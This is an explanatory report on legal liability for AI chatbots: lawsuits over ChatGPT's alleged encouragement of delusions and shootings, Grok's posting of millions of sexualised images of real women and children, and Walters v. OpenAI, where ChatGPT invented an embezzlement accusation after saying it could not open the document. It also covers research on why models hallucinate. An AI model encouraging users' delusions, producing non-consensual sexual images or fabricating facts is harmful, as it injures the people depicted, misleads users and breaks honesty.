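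Plaintiffs have also won two procedural rulings against OpenAI, neither of which decides the question. *Lyons v. OpenAI* is a federal lawsuit over Soelberg's death, separate from the state case over his mother's. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the lawsuit because it overlapped with the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The Daily Journal (2026) explains that federal courts may defer to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. The *Lyons* claims may proceed, but he did not rule on their merits.

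On the same day, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend claims that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her.

### Violence and foreseeability

A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

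The argument is reasonable up to a point. Many people ask about weapons for innocent reasons, and a duty to report every alarming conversation would send the police many false alarms, along with the private thoughts of people who did not intend to hurt anyone. American courts do not normally require a business to protect strangers from its customers' crimes.

It works less well where OpenAI had already identified the person. Seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco concern a shooting on 10 February 2026 at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported the families' claim that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. If that is right, the company had evidence about a particular person and a particular kind of crime, and a jury could ask why it did not report the attacker. The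 woman in the stalking case similarly alleges that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous.

These cases differ from the sycophantic update because a company can fail to report a dangerous user even if its model is faultless. The two problems overlap when a model is alleged to have encouraged the attacker, since both the user's crime and the model's tendency to agree with him may have contributed to the harm. In a statement on the stalking lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it has continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people towards real-world support.

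### The states' lawsuits

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the university shooting, and the state sued the company in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more lawsuits. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages but were filed separately, so many of the same claims are now before nine state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the October complaints.

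The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The harms they cite include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of manipulating users into spending more time with ChatGPT. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the material covers other flaws, including agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

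Consumer protection law lets states avoid some of the difficulties the families face. An attorney general typically has to show that a company's statements were misleading, but usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. Whether ChatGPT is legally a product also matters less. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic on similar grounds.

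The states say that warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. They accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing. Bernard and Hendrix describe these as claims in newly filed complaints, and no court has yet tested them. The public record on GPT-4o supports part of the states' account. OpenAI has admitted that it squeezed the tests in 2024, that it had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process in April 2025, and that it went ahead despite its testers' unease. It has not admitted that anyone warned its leaders of a danger to vulnerable users before the launch in May 2024. The plaintiffs would need internal documents or testimony to prove that someone did. Such evidence would make it much harder for OpenAI to present GPT-4o's sycophancy as something it failed to notice.

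## Grok's sexualised images: whether the fault lay with users or with the product

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late December 2025 it let anyone with an X account edit photos with Grok. Within about two weeks the chatbot had posted millions of sexualised images, many showing real women and some showing children. OpenAI could say that GPT-4o had flattered people against its instructions. Grok was mostly doing what its users asked, and xAI blames them.

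### How the images spread

X users can have Grok alter a picture in someone else's post by tagging Grok's account in a reply and typing an instruction. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* gives "Remove her clothes" as an example. Grok then posts the altered picture publicly, where the person in it may well see it.

Paying X users had been able to do this since 2024. According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a proposed class action, xAI opened the feature to everyone on X on 24 December 2025. The Independent dates a tool for altering real photos to 29 December, so there may have been more than one change that week.

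PPC Land's *Grok safety failure* quotes an apology that Grok generated for posting a picture on 28 December of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 14, "in sexualized attire". xAI's leaders issued no similar apology. A chatbot will often apologise for whatever a user accuses it of, so Grok's apology isn't an admission by the company.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Some of that fourteenfold rise probably came from the new free access, but Musk had also advertised this use of the tool to an enormous audience.

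### How many images there were

Conger and colleagues at the Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models. The first picked out images containing women, the second classified those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The journalists concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives

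12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to a total of about 23,000. Because there were so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling error. It counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, whether or not the person had agreed to the picture. Its 3 million is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images, nor is its 23,000 a count of illegal ones. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more than the estimate supports. However, both studies covered only what Grok posted on X and missed anything that people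 made privately in its app.

The Times's own count is useful because Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, though a court dismissed the case. Even the lower figure is very large. For comparison, the Times noted that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the biggest sites for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

### The restrictions in January

On 8 January 2026, X first limited image generation through Grok to paying users. Non-paying users who asked for an undressed picture got a reply inviting them to subscribe, and critics accused the company of charging for abuse. A paywall makes offenders easier to identify, which fits xAI's view that they are the ones to pursue, but it did not stop them. The plaintiffs in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* cite researchers' estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 such images an hour the day after the restriction began.

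About a week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. For Grok's app and website, xAI promised to block revealing images of real people only where they are illegal, and the Washington Post found that Americans could still make them in the app.

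Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people when the user had said the people pictured did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

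### What xAI knew beforehand

Much of the evidence that xAI knew of the risk was public. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. In February 2025, Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post" (not safe for work, usually sexual), according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. That June, a post on X about Grok undressing real women in images got more than 27 million views. In August, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. A reporter who asked it for pictures of Taylor Swift, without mentioning nudity, got topless videos of her.

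In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The same description fits its response to requests to sexualise photos.

The same month, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and other developers had promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI published a short model card in August.

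The lack of a prompt and thorough system card for Grok 4 mainly shows that outsiders had little means of checking xAI's safety work in the months before the image feature opened to everyone. It is weak evidence about the photos, because such a card might not have covered undressing people. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually concern things like biological weapons, and Grok 4 is not the photo editor.

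The most damaging evidence comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, and much of it rests on anonymous sources. Two people told the Post that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Dozens of people did similar work at OpenAI and other rivals. According to one source, X's filters were poorly suited to the new images because they detected child abuse material by matching it against a database of known pictures, which would not include newly edited ones.

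Others described a decision to loosen the rules. Three people said xAI originally told staff to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to make it. Two people said that had changed by the summer of 2025. One of them, who worked on the image generator, often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This figure is one person's impression, not a measured rate. The Post also has documents, including a waiver warning staff that they would be exposed to sexual and disturbing content. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

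The case that xAI knew of the flaw can be made from public reporting alone. By December 2025, news reports had shown that Grok would undress real people on request, and xAI then gave the editing tool to everyone on X for free. The anonymous staff members' accounts of internal warnings would matter more for punitive damages, since repeated warnings are better evidence of recklessness than a viral post that executives may have missed. It is still unclear who approved the December release and whether that person had seen the warnings.

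### The argument that users are responsible

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January, X's Safety account announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes gets round this, and that xAI then fixes the bug immediately. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

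There are good reasons to hold users responsible. Somebody chose the photo, typed the request and meant to humiliate the person in it. A bikini picture can be a joke between friends, an advertisement with a paid model, or harassment, and the user can distinguish these much more reliably than the software can. People have long been able to undress someone in Photoshop, and few would blame Adobe for the resulting images.

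Prosecuting users can also work. One plaintiff in the class action says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and police arrested him on charges related to child abuse material. No one would think him less guilty because a chatbot made the pictures. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's statement that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts for child-exploitation images and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The article adds that xAI strictly prohibits sexualised images of people without their consent. Rules on the tool can also restrict innocent uses, such as a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers, an example from the Minnesota dispute.

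### Why predictable requests count against xAI

The requests in January involved very little hacking. People typed "Remove her clothes" or asked for a smaller bikini, and Grok produced the images. Any tester who spent an afternoon on the photo editor would have tried these requests. The developer's fault is harder to judge when users defeat safeguards with elaborate tricks, because the developer at least tried to stop them.

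The argument about consent is weaker than it looks, because a developer that can't tell whether someone in a photo has consented can block all requests to undress people in photos, although this would also block some harmless pictures. Uncertainty about consent also doesn't explain why Grok complied in Reuters' tests after the user had said the person had not consented.

Grok also does much more than Photoshop. The user needs no skill, the image takes seconds, and Grok itself publishes it on a network run by the same company. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services. Grok's larger role could matter in court because Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for users' posts, covers only information that somebody else provided. It is unsettled whether an image that the company's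 own model made from a user's photo and a few words counts as information the user provided.

Punishing users also comes too late to protect the people in the pictures. A South Carolina woman who is suing posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found Grok's sexualised version the next day. Suspending the user's account would not remove copies of the image. She had only posted a photo, whereas OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine* at least concerned someone who had made the requests himself.

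Most other large developers had already restricted such edits. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI and Google remove sexual images from their training data, and developers routinely screen requests and hire outsiders to attack a model before release. They allege that xAI did not do these things properly. This evidence doesn't show how often rivals' tools refused the same requests, and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee now at Berkeley, told the Post that the industry is weakening its guardrails. But such restrictions were common enough to show that a safer design was available, as General Motors' Super Cruise did in *Benavides*.

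xAI then adopted one of the missing precautions itself, blocking most bikini edits on X about three weeks after it had opened the feature to everyone. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but allow it as proof that the fix was feasible if the company denies this. On cost, xAI would have trouble showing that a block was too expensive to install in December when it managed one in January under pressure from regulators. The benefit would have been large, even if the block had stopped only half of the images.

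A jury could accept all this and still put most of the blame on the users, as the *Benavides* jury did with the driver. But xAI can't easily defend the claim that it bears none of the blame.

### Whether this was an alignment failure

xAI does not seem to have barred Grok from making sexualised images of adults. The plaintiffs quote a system prompt, published by xAI, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless instructed otherwise. The file's name refers to a reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the prompt may not have governed the photo editor, but it is consistent with the spicy mode and the reported change in labelling. xAI's terms forbade users from undressing people without consent, but such a rule has no effect on a model unless engineers also put it into the model's training, its instructions or a filter.

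Grok's sexualised images of children are a better candidate for an alignment failure than its images of adults. Its safety instructions reportedly told it not to create child sexual abuse material, and xAI can't have wanted it to. But xAI could have prevented many of these images without new alignment research, by using a filter that blocked requests to undress anyone. Such a filter wouldn't have had to guess who was under 18.

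Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a model respects the interests of everyone it affects. Grok was badly misaligned in that sense, since it served users at the expense of the people in the photos. But better methods for making a model follow its developer's wishes would not have helped much, because xAI seems to have wanted a model with few restrictions on sexual content.

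Competition explains part of that wish. Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's App Store. Two of the Post's sources said Musk was pushing a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. The scandal did no commercial harm in the short run. Grok's average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and it climbed into the top ten. That is a reason for industry-wide rules, because a rival might conclude that it too could loosen its limits without losing users. But competition is a poor excuse for xAI, since OpenAI and Google were competing for the same users and kept tighter limits.

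### Regulators in the UK, the EU and California

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal content, update that assessment before any significant change to the service, and take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026).

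UK law covers the platform much better than the model. AI images that users share on a social network count as user-generated content, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, so X has the same duties towards them as towards any other post. But Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, and a picture made in private with the same model can fall outside the Online Safety Act.

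In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It dropped, for now, the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a gap in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as open, with no finding that X had broken the law. If the evidence supports it, the next formal step would be a provisional notice setting out the breach, to which X could respond.

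The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment for Grok's features before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The duty to send one applies to the decision to release the features, so X could have breached it even if users are entirely to blame for the images.

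X's record of assessing Grok's risks looks weak. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, and that X was wrong to leave it out. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had still not decided the case. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photos, took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will do more than enforcing the old ones would.

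California moved faster at first. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days later, giving the company five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says xAI had built the spicy mode into its models and used it in marketing, which is close to an accusation that the product was working as designed. One of the laws Bonta cited, on deepfake pornography, had been in force for only two weeks. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reported that he also gave xAI some credit for its first restrictions. In September, KQED was still describing his inquiry as an investigation, with no result.

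### The lawsuits so far

A South Carolina woman filed the proposed class action in a California federal court on 23 January, and it now has four plaintiffs. According to ClassAction.org's *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*, their lawyers use the language of product liability, calling Grok "defective" and "unreasonably dangerous". Their design claim is simpler than the one over GPT-4o's sycophancy because they can point to particular filters they say were missing.

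xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case while related criminal proceedings continued, and to move it to Texas, where X's terms tell users to sue. It said the three plaintiffs who use X had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of the updated terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. On 28 September 2026 the judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. He had earlier let the plaintiffs remain anonymous because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Neither ruling decides whether Grok was defective.

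Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York over sexualised Grok images of herself, some based on pictures from her childhood. A federal judge denied her an emergency injunction in January, and in July a judge refused to pause the case's transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Three minors filed another proposed class action in California in March, under laws on child sexual abuse material.

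xAI has gone to court itself over Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps* describes as the first outright ban by a US state. The company asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor had signed it. Judge Donovan Frank refused that request and two later ones, most recently on 9 September. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reports his reasons, which were that xAI had waited too long and had not shown enough irreparable harm. The law remains in force while xAI appeals, and Frank has not ruled on whether it is valid.

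## Chatbots known to state falsehoods: Walters v. OpenAI

xAI could say that users had asked for Grok's images. Developers have no such answer for a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, because the user normally wanted the truth. They have known about the problem for as long as they have sold chatbots, they warn users about it on the screen, and none of them has solved it. In May 2025, a Georgia state court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, the clearest ruling so far on whether a company that releases a model in that condition is liable for what it makes up.

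### An invented accusation

Mark Walters is a radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at the website AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway. It wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it described as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement.

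The real lawsuit did not accuse Walters of anything, and he was not a party to it. According to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT made up a passage when Riehl asked for the relevant one, then made up an entire complaint with the wrong case number.

Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board. According to the ABA Journal, he established in about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation that June.

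### What the court decided

Judge Tracie Cason let the case proceed in January 2024 without explaining why. On 19 May 2025, after the evidence had been gathered, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. Her three independent grounds concerned what the reader believed, whether OpenAI was at fault, and whether Walters had suffered any damage.

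In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason considered a reader in Riehl's position, who knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". OpenAI's brief noted that a line directly below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link, and had given a knowledge cutoff date that fell before the lawsuit began. Cason concluded that a reasonable user given those warnings would have checked the accusation before believing it, and Riehl did check it and did not believe it.

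Walters had objected to this use of disclaimers. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compares OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who passes on a story while admitting that it may be untrue. The comparison is fair, since people who spread a damaging rumour can't usually escape liability by adding that they aren't sure of it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), filed by a New York University law clinic in support of neither side, argued similarly that a disclaimer is only one circumstance among many, and that OpenAI also marketed ChatGPT as reliable. The clinic thought ChatGPT's tendency to contradict its own warnings, by summarising a document it had just said it couldn't open, should count in Walters's favour. OpenAI's expert called the same contradictions "red flags" that should have put Riehl on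 guard.

Walters's most relevant argument about known flaws was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the model would hallucinate. Cason rejected this. "Such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," she wrote (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*), because a developer would be liable for every error, no matter how much care it had taken to prevent them. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

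Cason did not rule that releasing a model prone to hallucination is always careful enough. Walters lost partly because he had not identified a precaution that a reasonable publisher would have taken but OpenAI had not. Musser and colleagues had suggested how a plaintiff might do that. They proposed using product liability law to judge a developer's design choices before release, and agency law, which covers responsibility for those who act on one's behalf, to judge its supervision afterwards. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit was terrible, still saw a weakness in relying on industry practice, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard and so will probably always meet it.

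Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Cason required evidence about the particular output that Riehl received, and OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes in general was not enough. OpenAI's staff had never seen the sentence about Walters, so even a precisely measured hallucination rate would not have helped him under this test.

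Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. The law presumes some harm from a false accusation of crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, in part because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

### Readers who believe the output

The facts strongly favored OpenAI. The only known reader was an experienced user who had the true document. The plaintiff was a public figure who called no expert and conceded that he had lost nothing. A plaintiff with a more trusting reader could overcome the first ground but would still have to prove fault.

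Many people trust what chatbots tell them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and in *Coomer v. Lindell* a judge found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases and points out that a run of correct answers makes a later fabrication more dangerous, because the user has stopped checking. Riehl's conversation also began with an accurate summary. The paper's physics-based account of when a model starts to fabricate relies on a drastically simplified model, but its point about trust doesn't depend on that account. Courts in these cases have punished the lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file, a duty that a patient or a teenager doesn't have.

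The ruling is also a poor guide to cases of bodily harm. An invented accusation harms its target only if somebody believes it, which is why Riehl's scepticism was so important. If someone is injured by taking a drug dose that a chatbot falsely called safe, the injury is the same whether or not a reasonable reader would have been suspicious. The families suing OpenAI over suicides also do not have to prove that ChatGPT made a defamatory statement. OpenAI's disclaimer might help it answer a claim that it failed to warn people, though a warning about inaccurate facts does not cover the risk of encouraging a delusion. The disclaimer would help less against a claim that a safer design was available.

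### Later defamation cases

The most closely watched case is now *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and shooting a man, among other things. His complaint lists 22 statements made between August and October 2025. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case.

Unlike Walters, Starbuck has a history of complaints to the company. He says that he first alerted Google in December 2023, tagging its chief executive on X, and that a Google employee corresponded with him for weeks without fixing the problem. He complained publicly again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. He also says that two people approached him about what Google's AI had told them,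 and that one of them believed he had joined the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

If the letters named particular falsehoods, Google knew about specific errors, which is much more than knowing that its models sometimes err. The riot claim appears four times in the complaint, between 15 and 27 August. Google could probably block a specific false claim after being told about it, but that would not stop the model from generating new accusations. Adams did not have the letters and so did not know which statements they mentioned.

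Starbuck's other evidence of malice is much weaker. He says Google's AI generated text admitting that it was deliberately biased against people the company's executives dislike, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational". A chatbot isn't a reliable source on its maker's motives, and Starbuck is asking the court to trust the output of a system that he says constantly lies about him. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Adams nevertheless thought it premature to dismiss the possibility.

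Her decision establishes little about liability. She had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and Google had agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory. Google says a disclaimer covers its AI tools, but Starbuck's complaint doesn't mention one. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost sixteen months later.

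*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be a better test, because the plaintiff says it lost business. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million. The case returned to state court in January 2026. If the court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company will not need to prove actual malice, and the outcome could depend on whether Google took reasonable care.

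Other disputes have ended without a ruling on the main questions. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, one man's claim against Microsoft went to arbitration, and Starbuck settled an earlier lawsuit against Meta.

A Munich court took a tougher line in June 2026, ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable when they are false (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

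### Why hallucination persists

Cason accepted that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucination. Four months later, three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which explains why such work falls short and traces hallucination to both stages of training. As an example, they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

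While learning to predict text in the first stage, a model can pick up spelling because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals a birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

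The misjudgement rate is how often the model would wrongly classify statements from an even mix of true and false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the real frequencies, and the first stage of training normally keeps it small. If |V|/|E| and δ are both close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of such statements will make errors in at least 20% of what it writes. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

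That does not make hallucination inevitable in the finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but they argue that it often teaches the opposite, because the tests developers want their models to do well on give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

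Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. On such a test, guessing earns an expected 0.6 points and abstaining earns 0, so it should guess. It should also guess if it is only 5% sure. If the test deducts 3 points for an error, the expected score for guessing becomes

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model should abstain. With that penalty, guessing breaks even at 75% confidence. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when the model's confidence is above t. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9 points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

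Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details. Developers advertise new models with these scores, so a company that trained its model to abstain when unsure would look worse than a rival whose equally knowledgeable model always guessed. The researchers therefore want to change how the main benchmarks score answers, since one more specialised hallucination test would not outweigh the others.

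This structural explanation is convenient for OpenAI, whose researchers mostly wrote the paper. It seems right as far as it goes, because the arithmetic holds regardless of who does it. But the paper relies on theory and a survey of scoring rules, and does not measure how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. A developer can also penalise errors in its own training, regardless of how public leaderboards score models.

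### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that does penalise errors. Its questions cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Besides the overall score, it reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

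The rate shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. It does not mean that this share of all its answers is wrong. Results from autumn 2026 varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
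| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The OpenAI figure comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others date from October.

A low hallucination rate isn't necessarily impressive, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon is more interesting because it also had the best net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, those scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and that Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

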